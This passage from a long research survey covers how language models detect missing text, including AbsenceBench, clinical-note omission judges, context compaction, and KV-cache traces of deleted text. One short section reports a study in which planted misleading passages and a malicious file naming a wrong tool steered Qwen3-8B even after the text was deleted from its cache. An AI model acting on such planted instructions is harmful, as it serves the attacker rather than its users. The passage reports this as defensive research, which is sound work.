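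A deleted line can be hard to notice in a poem because the next line is hard to predict. In Fu and colleagues' sample, the line "To me, I give these weedy rhymes" is missing between "And so, to you, who always were" and "In memory of early times". The two remaining lines nearly make a sentence. A reader who expects couplets might notice that "times" has lost its rhyme, but unrhymed verse would lack even that clue.

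Suppose a line has a total surprisal of 45 bits after the line that originally preceded it, and 48 bits after the cut. If other lines in the poem range from 30 to 60 bits, the extra 3 bits won't stand out. But a model that has memorized the poem predicts "To me", so "In" has about as high a surprisal as 129 does in the number sequence.

In an October 2026 experiment, *AutoIndexer*, Ishida, Luong and colleagues measured how well a model can use such clues. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model, to go back into a text it is continuing and insert, delete or replace words. They damaged ordinary documents and code and trained the model to undo the damage, with equal shares of insertions, deletions and replacements. They then tested it on intact drafts and on drafts with about five tokens missing, added or replaced, without showing it the original versions of the damaged drafts.

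| 100 drafts of each kind | Model made an edit | Edit covered the right span | Exact repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens missing | 43 | 26 | 10 |
| Random tokens added | 90 | 69 | 53 |
| Tokens replaced with random ones | 92 | 66 | 18 |
| Intact | 11 | – | – |

The model made an edit in 11 of the intact drafts, so some of the 43 edits to drafts with missing text are probably false alarms too. In one failure, the deletion turned the color code #949BA6 into #949, which is also a valid color. The model went past it, opened an edit 152 tokens later and inserted nothing.

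Ishida and colleagues also compared how likely the model was to start an edit in a damaged draft and in the intact version of the same text. Missing tokens raised this probability in 90 percent of the pairs, but on average only from 0.027 to 0.045. Added tokens raised it from 0.026 to 0.088. So the missing text usually affected the model's computation, though often too weakly to trigger an edit.

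The random tokens, like the Harry Potter lines, were easy to spot. In one draft, the word "brutal" appeared in the middle of a Java import statement. Using such obvious insertions must account for part of the difference between 43 and 90, and more plausible ones would have made the comparison fairer.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on attention. They planted errors in answer keys, which list the acceptable answers to a question, and had models review them. The models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. The difference was smaller after subtracting false alarms on correct keys. Detection was then 30 points above the false-alarm rate for wrong inclusions and 9 points above it for omissions, and the 9 was not clearly above zero.

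By their account, a reviewer can check each listed answer with a yes-or-no question, but has to think of a missing answer before checking for it. Thinking of it is as hard as writing the key, and a human reviewer would have the same difficulty. This account works well when there is no original to compare against, and it fits with Fox and colleagues' finding that models miss fewer omissions in medical notes if they first list the facts to check. It explains less of the difficulty on AbsenceBench, where the original contains every line that could be missing.

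### Documents cut in training

Training may also teach models to carry on as if nothing were missing. Developers usually make fixed-length training sequences by joining documents end to end, often with a marker after each one, and cutting the result into equal pieces.

*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens, joined end to end and cut into sequences of 8 tokens. The cuts fall after tokens 8, 16 and 24 and split the first three documents, although only the first was too long to fit in one sequence.

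When a document is split between training sequences, the second half starts a new sequence with nothing to show that the beginning is missing. It may use a variable defined before the cut, or include a summary saying that an earthquake struck "on Monday morning" when only the first half gave the day. Training still rewards the model for predicting those words. Ding and colleagues argue that the model therefore learns to produce details that its input doesn't support, and sometimes to ignore the input even when the details are there.

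They tested this by packing documents into sequences whole, cutting only those longer than a full sequence. They trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters with and without this packing. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, whole-document packing reduced the share of generated programs with an undefined name from 9.5 to 4.0 percent. On questions where the passage contradicts what the model learned in training, it raised the share of correct answers from 45.6 to 51.0 percent at the shorter of two sequence lengths.

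Training data could also help explain why insertions are easier to find. It often includes text that starts partway through, but rarely a line about Harry Potter in the middle of an old poem.

Ding and colleagues measured how often models make things up or ignore their input, not whether they notice missing text. Their closest test is SQuAD, a reading benchmark whose 2018 version includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. Scores rose from 53.9 to 61.6 percent with the shorter sequences, but the paper doesn't report answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

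The training cuts also remove the beginning or end of a document, and rarely leave text on both sides of a gap. They resemble the truncation of Ana's conversation more than the deletion of a line from a poem. Ishida and colleagues' results suggest that practice alone doesn't remove the difference, since their model practiced equally with missing and added text and still did much worse on missing text. However, that practice covered only about 200 million tokens, far fewer than the model's original training.

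*Improving Continual Pre-training Through Seamless Data Packing* (2025) proposes overlapping neighboring pieces of text to preserve more context across these cuts. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) examines how packing affects models' answers to questions that require combining several facts, and notes that researchers still know little about its effect on models' abilities. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would train one model on whole documents and another on cut ones, then compare how well they find gaps.

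### The feature-positive effect

People and animals show a similar asymmetry, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Around 1970, Herbert Jenkins and Robert Sainsbury trained pigeons with two displays that differed only in one small feature, such as a dot. The pigeons easily learned to tell the displays apart if the dot meant food. If the dot meant no food, so that its absence was the signal to peck, most kept pecking at both. Later experiments found that adult humans also learn more slowly when the absence of a feature is the clue. People don't always show the effect, though. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing notes caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors. Fu and colleagues suggest that models fail at this task for completely different reasons than people do. The causes may differ, but Fu and colleagues didn't give their task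 to people, so their results can't show whether the weakness is peculiar to models.

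## Clinical notes: model judges that miss what was left out

A program can find every missing line in AbsenceBench because each one appears word for word in the original. This doesn't work for a doctor's note, which is far shorter than the conversation it records and uses different words. Most of what the patient said is rightly left out, so a reviewer has to decide which omissions matter. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested language models as reviewers of doctors' notes. The models could usually tell a correct note from one with a false statement, but most did little better than chance when an important fact was missing.

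### Scribes and judges

An ambient scribe records a consultation and uses a language model to draft the clinical note, which the clinician then reviews and signs. In dictation, by contrast, the clinician speaks the note into a microphone, as *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains. Some companies also check the scribe's drafts with an LLM judge, another model that compares the draft with the transcript and reports any errors it finds.

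In *dont ignore omissions*, Reiter (2026) gives the example of a patient who tells the doctor about feeling hot all the time. The summary leaves this out, which could lead to a misdiagnosis.

Estimates of how often scribes omit information depend on who checks the notes. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven commercial scribes and found that omissions dominated the errors. In three other audits, omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found a share of only 23.1 percent in 565 notes from three commercial scribes. They had a panel of models reject every proposed error it could defensibly reject, and the panel upheld 32.2 percent of the proposed wrong doses but only 6.1 percent of the proposed omissions. The low share may therefore be due as much to the panel as to the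 scribes.

Estimates agree more closely on the share of notes with an omission. The panel confirmed an omission in 15.4 percent of notes, and physicians who rated 356 AI drafts for *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reported accidental omissions in 18 percent.

### Building notes with a known omission

To test a judge, Fox and colleagues needed notes they knew lacked a particular fact. They used recorded UK consultations between doctors and actors, simulated US consultations, and scenarios of their own. The first two collections came with notes by clinicians, but these couldn't serve as an answer key because all 98 that the team audited had important discrepancies with the transcripts. The UK notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies each, and the US notes averaged 7.1.

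They built the key from the transcripts instead. A model listed the facts that each transcript established, other model calls criticized the list, and a model then corrected the note to match it, producing the "clean" note. They already had lists of the facts for 27 of their own scenarios, and the extraction recovered 646 of the 650 listed facts.

Next they deleted one fact from a clean note. This was harder than it sounds, because clinical notes repeat themselves. Of the 1,791 facts they located, the notes stated 32 percent more than once, often in the patient's history and again in the doctor's reasoning. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed a check by two other models. In most of the failures the fact was still there somewhere, or the note no longer read naturally. They threw the failures out, and graded each omission by how much of the fact survives:

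- In a complete removal, nothing survives (150 pairs).
- With a fragment trace, part of the removed statement or its immediate neighbor survives (86 pairs).
- With a restatement trace, a second statement of the same fact survives elsewhere in the note (57 pairs).

The full set has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a flawed version of it. The flawed version lacks a fact in 298 pairs and contains an added or altered statement in the other 202. The tests exclude five omission pairs because their consultations had been used to tune prompts, so the counts above cover the remaining 293 omission pairs.

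### Paired discrimination

The main measure gives the judge both notes of a pair, one at a time, and compares the two scores:

paired discrimination = share of pairs where the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties

A tie counts as half, so a judge that always gives both notes the same score gets 0.5, the same as one that guesses. One judge scored the note with the omission lower in 27 percent of pairs, tied in 63 percent, and scored it higher in the remaining 10 percent. Its result was 0.27 + 0.315, or about 0.585.

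Fox and colleagues tried eight designs for the judge, covering every combination of three choices. The judge either checked only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, or also checked whether anything important was missing. It answered either yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. They asked it either once, or eight times and combined the answers. The judge was GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, a cheap setting that they considered typical of deployed systems.

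| Judge checks | Answer | Calls | Paired: added or altered content | Paired: omissions | Flags notes with omissions | Flags clean notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
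| Support and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across the eight designs, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. In four of the designs, the judge was not asked about omissions. A note can leave out a fact even when the transcript supports every word in it, so a judge that follows its instructions in those designs should score roughly 0.5 on omissions. The fair comparison is among the other four designs, where judges scored 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions.

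A clinic has no clean version of the same note to compare with, so the last two columns matter more in practice. The two yes/no judges that looked for omissions flagged about 40 percent of the notes that had one, but also a third of the clean notes. None of the eight judges flagged notes with omissions clearly more often than clean notes while keeping false alarms at a tolerable rate.

The way the researchers built the pairs could explain some of the difference. All the pairs with added or altered content come from an earlier batch, in which a model rewrote the note, while 185 of the 293 omissions come from a later batch made mostly by direct deletion. The best judge scored 0.634 on all the omissions and 0.610 on the later ones, so it must have scored about 0.68 on those from the earlier batch. That is still far below 0.939, so the batches can't explain much of the difference.

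The choice of model matters more. Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the one-call scoring prompt that asks about completeness, scored 0.961 on added or altered content and 0.683 on omissions. It flagged about 20 percent of notes with omissions and 2 percent of clean ones. So the asymmetry also appears in a second model family, but the failure on single notes is partly a fact about GPT-5.4 at that setting. (Gemini doesn't allow reasoning to be switched off completely, which may have helped it.)

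### Remedies that moved the threshold

Most of the attempted remedies in effect lowered the judge's threshold for flagging a note, which catches more omissions but also flags more clean notes if the judge can barely tell the two apart. When the one-call yes/no judge was also told to look for missing information, the share of notes with omissions that it flagged rose from 9.6 to 40.3 percent, and its false alarm rate rose from 8.9 to 31.8 percent. Asking the judge eight times instead of once helped a little in paired comparisons, but not enough to make it useful on a single note.

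Changing the prompt partly worked in one case. Fox and colleagues tested a commercially used judge whose prompt stated that omissions are not errors. Deleting that statement didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1 to 25.6 percent while false alarms stayed at 12.1 percent, so the improvement wasn't just a shift in the threshold. The paired score was still only 0.556.

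They also tried GEPA, a method in which one model reads a judge's mistakes and rewrites its prompt, keeping the rewrites that score better. For the ordinary scoring judge, the winning prompt gained 7.3 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but only 0.4 points on 47 new ones. Three runs of the original prompt on those 47 consultations had differed by as much as 12 points, so the 0.4-point gain is well within the variation between runs.

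They argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing to check, and they connect this to Fu and colleagues' no-key hypothesis. That can't be the whole explanation, since the fact missing from the note is still in the transcript the judge has just read. But nothing prompts the judge to look for that fact among dozens of others.

### Checking one fact at a time

The approach that worked best supplies that reason. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) had already measured omissions in medical summaries by listing the facts in a dialogue and identifying those missing from the summary. Fox and colleagues built a judge based on the same idea.

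One of their test notes lacked a positive Murphy's sign, which is pain that makes a patient stop breathing in when the doctor presses below the right ribs. It suggests an inflamed gallbladder. The best ordinary judge read the transcript and the note, gave eight scores, and would have flagged the note if their average had fallen below 8. It passed the note in all three runs. The fact-by-fact check went as follows:

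1. A model read the transcript, without seeing the note, and listed the important facts with supporting quotations. The average list had 39 facts, and this one included the sign.
2. A second model removed facts that were unsupported, duplicated or out of place in a note, and graded the rest by severity. It graded the sign critical, meaning that an error about it could change the patient's care or put the patient at risk.
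3. The judge received the note and the list, without the grades, and marked each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It marked the sign absent.
4. Another call looked again for every fact marked absent. It could overturn a verdict only by quoting the words in the note that stated the fact, and it didn't overturn this one.
5. A fixed rule flagged the note because a critical fact was absent. The flag named the sign.

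The last step catches more omissions than averaging the verdicts into a coverage score, because one missing fact in about 38 barely changes an average. Clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with omissions averaged 0.929. With false alarms held at 2.1 percent, a threshold on the average caught 7.6 percent of omissions, while the rule caught 20.6 percent from the same verdicts.

The list accounts for only part of the improvement. On the 47 consultations held out for testing, the one-call scoring judge had a paired score of 0.570 on omissions. Giving it the list but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634. A simpler version of the fact-by-fact check, without grades or a second look, reached 0.786.

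The result could be circular, because the researchers built the benchmark in much the same way as the first check, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the fact lists for both. But a cruder check, with different prompts and a list written by GPT-5.4, scored 0.801 on the same pairs, so a shared model is an unlikely explanation. Both checks still assume, as the benchmark does, that a good note contains the listed facts, and a sensible clinician might leave some of them out.

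A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the fact-by-fact check and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which method had produced which verdict, and sided with the fact-by-fact check every time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the physician was Fox, the lead author, who designed the study and works at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools. In two of the ten cases, the ordinary judge may also have been reacting to a different, real error that the physician wasn't asked about. However, the team published its prompts and data, and the judge from its own commercial product did badly.

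### The same idea in one prompt

One of GEPA's earlier winning prompts told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. But GEPA had tested every prompt with reasoning switched off, so the judge had no room to do this. Fox and colleagues reran the prompt with a large reasoning budget. Clean notes now nearly always scored exactly 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

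| | Fact-by-fact check | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flags notes with omissions | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Flags clean notes | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Flags critical omissions | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Flags restatement traces | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Paired score, added or altered content | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost | $0.45 per note | $0.046 per call |

The single prompt catches more but also raises more false alarms, and no stricter cutoff makes it perform as well as the fact-by-fact check. It gives the clinician only a score, while a flag from the fact-by-fact check shows the clinician what to look for. The cost difference is also smaller than it appears in the last row. The 36.9 percent result takes three calls, or about $0.14 a note, and the fact-by-fact check costs the same if a service reviews about four notes per consultation and reuses the list. The fact-by-fact check looks only for missing facts, so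 a service also needs an ordinary judge to catch false statements.

Listing the facts may not be what makes the single prompt work. With the same reasoning budget, the plain scoring prompt had a paired score of 0.670 on omissions, and the prompt that lists facts had 0.669. When any score below 10 counted as a flag, Gemini with the plain prompt and almost no reasoning caught 44.9 percent of omissions, with 9.6 percent false alarms. Fox and colleagues warn that this cutoff may not work on other notes, but their own prompt may not either. The main evidence for listing facts is therefore the fact-by-fact check's clear lead in paired comparisons, which holds with either model as the judge.

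### When the fact survives elsewhere

Both methods fail when a deleted fact is still restated elsewhere in the note. In one consultation, the clean note recorded an important examination finding in both the examination section and the doctor's impression. The fact-by-fact check named the missing finding when both mentions were removed. But when only the first was removed, the examination section still read normally and no judge flagged the note, even though the impression relied on the missing finding.

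Whether this is a failure depends on what the note is for. The instructions for the simpler fact-by-fact check count a fact in "an unexpected section" as present, and the single prompt instructs the judge not to penalize a note for recording something once, so a judge that reports no omission is following its instructions. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of 61 such pairs the remaining mention is under a different heading, where someone who reads only the examination section won't see it. They suggest checking each section separately but haven't tried it.

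### Real notes

Each note in the benchmark has one planted flaw, but real notes are messier. Fox and colleagues ran three judges on 261 notes from their audit of commercial scribes. Of these, 87 had a confirmed omission and 174 had no confirmed error.

| Judge | Flags notes with a confirmed omission | Flags notes with no confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact-by-fact check | 51.7% | 22.4% |
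| Single prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Some of the apparent false alarms are probably real omissions that the strict panel did not count. The fact-by-fact check found an average of 2.0 facts absent per real note, compared with 1.1 on the benchmark. Even so, a clinic couldn't adopt the published cutoffs unchanged. The single prompt caught 32.2 percent of the omissions with a 5.2 percent false alarm rate, but this result is probably a little optimistic because the cutoff was chosen on these same notes. The fact-by-fact check flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of those 45 it appeared to identify the same fact as the panel.

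### How physicians compare

Fox and colleagues didn't test human reviewers on their notes, but for comparison they cite Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), who planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, PcMed Project's summary of the same experiment, reports that physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous messages on average.

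The physicians caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates partly because they missed so many of the factual errors. The one-call scoring judge that looked for both kinds of flaw flagged 59 percent of notes with added or altered content and 5 percent of notes with omissions. If rates from such different tasks can be compared, the physicians did better than that judge on omissions and worse on false statements. The physicians had no source document to check the drafts against, whereas the judge had the full transcript. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source found 50.4 percent of omissions.

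## What a model could know about text it no longer has

The judges in the clinical tests had the full transcript, and the models in AbsenceBench had the original document, but Ana's shopping assistant has neither. Once the harness drops her first message, the model has no information about her peanut allergy unless the remaining text reflects it. There are exceptions when a server keeps more than text.

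### The identical-input argument

The first premise is that a model's internal state in a fresh call depends only on its weights and its input. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a function from one sequence of tokens to another. The weights stay fixed during a conversation. The software picks tokens partly at random, but its random numbers don't depend on the deleted text.

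The second premise is that the removed text is no longer in the input. A harness may keep the full history on disk, but it normally continues from the shortened version. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that writing a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 per query with Claude Fable 5, and generating each summary would take about 26 minutes.

The third premise is that different histories can leave the same remaining text. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, write C(H) for the compacted form of a history H and point out that two histories can satisfy

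C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

There are far more possible histories of 100,000 tokens than summaries of 3,000, so some two histories, H₁ and H₂, must have the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂). If F is the function that the model computes and W its weights, then F(W, C(H₁)) = F(W, C(H₂)). Every activation is the same in both cases, so the activations can't indicate which history was summarized.

Truncation makes such pairs easy to construct. Suppose Ana named her three dishes in turn 3, and compare her conversation with two others that end the same way.

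| | History 1 | History 2 | History 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | Dinner for eight, one guest allergic to peanuts | Dinner for eight, no allergies | – |
| Turn 2 | Proposed menu | Proposed menu | – |
| Turns 3 to 5 | Shopping list, crunchy topping | Same words | Same words |
| Input after truncation | System prompt, turns 3 to 5 | Same | Same |

If the model suggests crushed peanuts with a probability of 0.4 in one of these histories, it does so with the same probability in all of them. It might ask about allergies instead, but it would be just as likely to ask in history 2, where there are no allergies. Similarly, an agent that breaks a deleted rule isn't ignoring it, since the rule is no longer in its context.

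The argument applies only to histories that leave exactly the same text, and a good summary leaves different text for histories that differ in important ways. But the summarizer has to choose what to keep before anyone asks the next question. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a known problem in communication theory, in which one party sends a single short message and the other must use it to answer questions without writing back. They gave Anthropic's compaction endpoint a list of 15,000 items and told it that the summary's only use would be to check whether an item was on the list. Answers based on the summary were close to random guessing. A Bloom filter, a data structure built for such checks, did much better at the same size.

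Information can also survive in a copy. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), a study of agents that must forget something, found that deleting an agent's stored record of a value changed nothing, because the value remained in the agent's summary, plan and cache.

### Knowing that text is missing and knowing what it was

Histories 1 and 2 differ in what the missing text contained. History 3 has no missing text, but it produces the same input. So in this case the model can't even tell whether any text is missing.

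A model can often infer that text is missing from cues in the text that remains, such as the format of a summary. If a user mentions "those dishes" after the menu has been removed, the phrase refers to something no longer there. A reply such as "yes, the second one" implies an earlier question. The model's own replies can also be evidence, since it wrote them when the removed text was still in its context. For example, a shopping list that conspicuously replaces peanut oil with another oil hints at a reason given earlier. A mismatch where the text was cut may also affect the model's activations, but that effect comes from the remaining text too.

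These cues usually reveal more about the existence of a gap than about its contents. "Yes, the second one" shows that someone offered at least two options, but not what they were. *Back from the Future* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much of the content is recoverable. Its "counter-causal surprise" is surprisal in reverse:

counter-causal surprise = −log₂ p(earlier token | the tokens that follow it)

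Suppose the remaining text mentions only an "allergy" and a model gives "peanuts" a probability of 1/8, which is a surprise of 3 bits. If a later message also rules out satay sauce, the probability might rise to 1/2, lowering the surprise to 1 bit. The method uses this score to decide which stored tokens a server can drop, on the grounds that a predictable token adds little to the later ones. With a low score, the model would probably guess well, but it would make the same guess if the allergy had been to sesame.

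### When the server keeps more than the text

The first premise specifies a *fresh* call because a server may otherwise reuse vectors that were computed from text it has since deleted. To save time, a server keeps a KV cache, which stores the key and value vectors the model has computed for each token. In all but the first layer, a token's vectors depend on the tokens before it, so the vectors for turn 3 can contain information from turn 1. If the server deletes the vectors for turn 1 but keeps those for turn 3, some effects of the deleted text may remain.

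This happens when a server edits the cache itself, usually by evicting entries to save memory. Ordinary prompt caching doesn't cause it, because the server reuses stored vectors only up to the first changed token and recomputes the rest. Anthropic clears old tool results before the prompt reaches Claude, so that doesn't cause it either.

In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) tested how much of a text's influence lies in later tokens. A model read a rule that it could cancel an order only if the status was "pending", followed by the status and further text. Li then changed the status in the cache without recomputing anything after it. The model kept deciding by the old status, and the cache entries for the status itself accounted for less than 1 percent of the decision. When Li recomputed the later tokens, the model used the new status.

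The model had apparently stored a conclusion in those later tokens, especially in punctuation and line breaks. Replacing the eight most influential positions produced 74 to 79 percent of the change in the decision, while replacing eight random positions produced at most 3.5 percent. Letting the model reason first removed the problem because it looked at the status again. This wouldn't work if the status had been deleted.

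The effect also appears with deletion. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on long documents with misleading passages inserted, chosen because they made the model answer questions wrongly. After each passage was deleted from the cache and the remaining positions were renumbered, the model still got 329 of 822 questions wrong, and about half of those wrong answers relied on the deleted passage. In a second test, a malicious file named a wrong tool for the model to use. The model still chose that tool in 53 of 100 tasks after the file was deleted.

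In the third test, the deleted text gave one number and the remaining text gave a different one. The model often produced the remaining number along with others that matched neither. An edited cache can therefore disrupt a model's output without revealing what was deleted.

The clearest evidence comes from *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to reason in blocks and summarize each block, after which the server deletes the block from the cache. The paper compared two setups with the same summary text. In one, the server kept the summary's vectors, which the model had computed while it could still attend to the full block. In the other, the model recomputed them from the prompt and the summaries alone. Qwen3-8B solved 66.1 percent of a set of competition problems with the original vectors and 50.8 percent with the recomputed ones.

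Some of that difference may have arisen because the model had trained only with summaries computed while their blocks were visible. The recomputed vectors were therefore unfamiliar as well as less informative.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Kontonis and colleagues hid a random five-digit passcode in a block of reasoning and trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the digits from the summaries' vectors. Guessing would get 10 percent of the digits right.

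| Vectors given to the probe | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the block with the passcode | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Next summary, computed after the block's deletion | 26.7% | 23.0% |
| Summary written before the passcode appeared | about 10% | about 10% |

The next summary never had access to the block, so the information must have reached it through the first summary's vectors. In this setting, the model's internal states can differ even when the remaining text is identical.

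Eviction can also be incomplete. Many methods choose entries separately for each group of attention heads, and *Random Attention* (2026) points out that a token is lost only when every group drops it. In its test on Qwen3-4B, three of the eight groups could each keep a planted fact usable without the others.

Nothing marks the loss either. *MomentKV* (2026) explains that after eviction, the usual methods recalculate the attention weights over the remaining entries. If three tokens had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the server evicts the first, the other two get 0.75 and 0.25, which still add up to 1.

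### Position numbers, recurrent models and encrypted items

Position numbers could leave a different kind of trace. Ana's system prompt takes up positions 1 to 50, and turns 1 and 2 take up the next 160. If the server evicts those turns and keeps the old numbers, position 211 directly follows position 50. That jump could reveal how much text is missing, though not what it was. If the server renumbers the remaining text, the jump disappears. Chai and colleagues renumber old cache blocks when they bring them back, because a model can't use them safely at inconsistent positions. Neither they nor Li and colleagues tested whether a model can report a jump.

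Recurrent models compress what they have processed into a fixed-size state and update it with each new token, so they don't need to keep an entry for every token. If the server carries this state forward, deleting text from the transcript doesn't remove its influence. If the server recomputes the state from the edited text, the identical-input argument applies. The cache experiments above tested attention caches, so they don't show how well a recurrent model could report text that survives only in its state.

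The identical-input argument applies to both current versions of Anthropic's compaction, because the model continues from a text summary.

OpenAI's encrypted item, which the company describes as carrying forward "key prior state and reasoning", is harder to classify. Earlier documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, used the phrase "latent understanding" and said that all user messages stayed word for word. The current version says only that the compacted window can include retained items.

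Those phrases might suggest stored activations, but the documentation also calls the result a "summary", which suggests text. Encryption doesn't necessarily hide the contents from the model, so an outsider could compact two histories that differ in one detail and then ask the model about that detail. A correct answer would show that the detail survived, but not in what form.

### Whether a model can notice such a trace

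A probe that finds a passcode in a model's vectors doesn't show that the model can report it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether a model can report such information, though they added content instead of deleting text. They pushed Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's activations toward a concept such as "death" while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They then stopped the injection, which left its effects only in the cache, and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The conversation's text was the same with and without the injection.

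By default, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, the probability rose to 39.9 percent after an injection and 0.8 percent without one. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. Injection did not change the answers to easy factual questions, but it shifted answers to confusing ones by up to 25.8 points, so some of the effect may come from general uncertainty.

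The model could often pick the injected concept from a list, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". The prompt's effect also varied between models. On Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cautions that traces in the cache may persist without the model recognizing them. Deletion could also be harder to detect than injection, because injection adds a strong signal. Nobody appears to have evicted text from a model's cache and then asked the model whether anything was missing.

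### When absence means that something never happened

If Ana asks whether she mentioned an allergy, the model is justified in answering "no" only if its input contains all the text she is asking about. She is asking about the whole conversation, but the input contains only turns 3 to 5, so the model should say that it can't tell. If she asks only about her latest message, "no" is correct.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether models can tell when an item's absence from a text means the answer is no and when it leaves the answer unknown. One example asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and none of the listed titles contains it. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the answer is no. If it shows only the top 20 search results or the papers in the main track, the answer is unknown.

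They built 2,500 such pairs from invented records. Both versions of a pair have the same question and facts, but only one has a record that covers the question. The table gives error rates for a plain prompt and for a prompt that stated the rule and asked the model to reason step by step.

| Model | Wrongly says "no", plain prompt | Wrongly says "no", rule and reasoning | Wrongly says "unknown", plain prompt | Wrongly says "unknown", rule and reasoning |
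|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 27.9% | 21.6% | 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 24.8% | 0.9% | 4.9% |

The remaining errors depended heavily on how the record indicated that it was partial. With the rule and reasoning, the models got both versions right in 95 to 100 percent of pairs that stated outright whether the record was complete or partial. When only the type of source implied it, they got both right in 6 to 15 percent of pairs, mostly because they treated partial records as complete. Min and colleagues assigned the labels by construction and checked a sample by hand, so the labels in a few of the implied cases may be debatable.

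Real documents gave a similar result. Haiku, again with the rule and reasoning, correctly answered "unknown" 27.8 percent of the time when given an incomplete selection of titles from two conference proceedings, and 98.1 percent of the time when given all the titles from only one of them.

Telling a model to be cautious helps only partly. Instructing Qwen to default to "unknown" cut its false "no" answers from 26.9 to 13.0 percent but raised its unnecessary "unknown" answers from 13.2 to 30.6 percent.

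All three models are small by late-2026 standards, and none of the records was a truncated conversation. Still, a truncated conversation usually gives even weaker signs of being incomplete than the implied cases did. The results suggest that a harness should state outright which earlier messages are missing.

### An experiment to separate inference from a trace

The cache studies already contain most of what a direct test would need. An experimenter could write a passage containing one of ten code words, followed by a text that gives no hint of the passage or the word. The model would then face the same remaining text under several conditions:

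| Condition | What the model processes first | Change to the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Remaining text only | None |
| Evicted | Passage and remaining text | Delete the passage from every head and renumber |
| Evicted, old positions | Passage and remaining text | Delete the passage from every head and keep the numbers |
| Noise | Remaining text only | Add random changes as large as those the passage caused |

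In each condition, the experimenter would ask whether earlier text is missing and which of the ten words it contained. The fresh condition measures inference and habit, because the model has only the remaining text. If the answer is "yes, something is missing" 20 percent of the time in the fresh condition and 50 percent after eviction, the extra 30 points must come from the cache.

Nothing is missing in the noise condition, so it would show whether the model is detecting a loss or only a disturbance. If the model reports a loss more often with the old position numbers than with new ones, that would suggest it is responding to the jump in the numbers. If it names the right word more than 10 percent of the time after eviction, it also has access to some of the content. Researchers should also run a probe, because it might find the word even when the model's answers are at chance. Questions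 with obvious answers, like those that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used, would show whether the model has become more likely to say "yes" in general.

This requires an open-weight model, since commercial APIs don't let outsiders edit the cache.

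## Deleted and altered text in a model's own output

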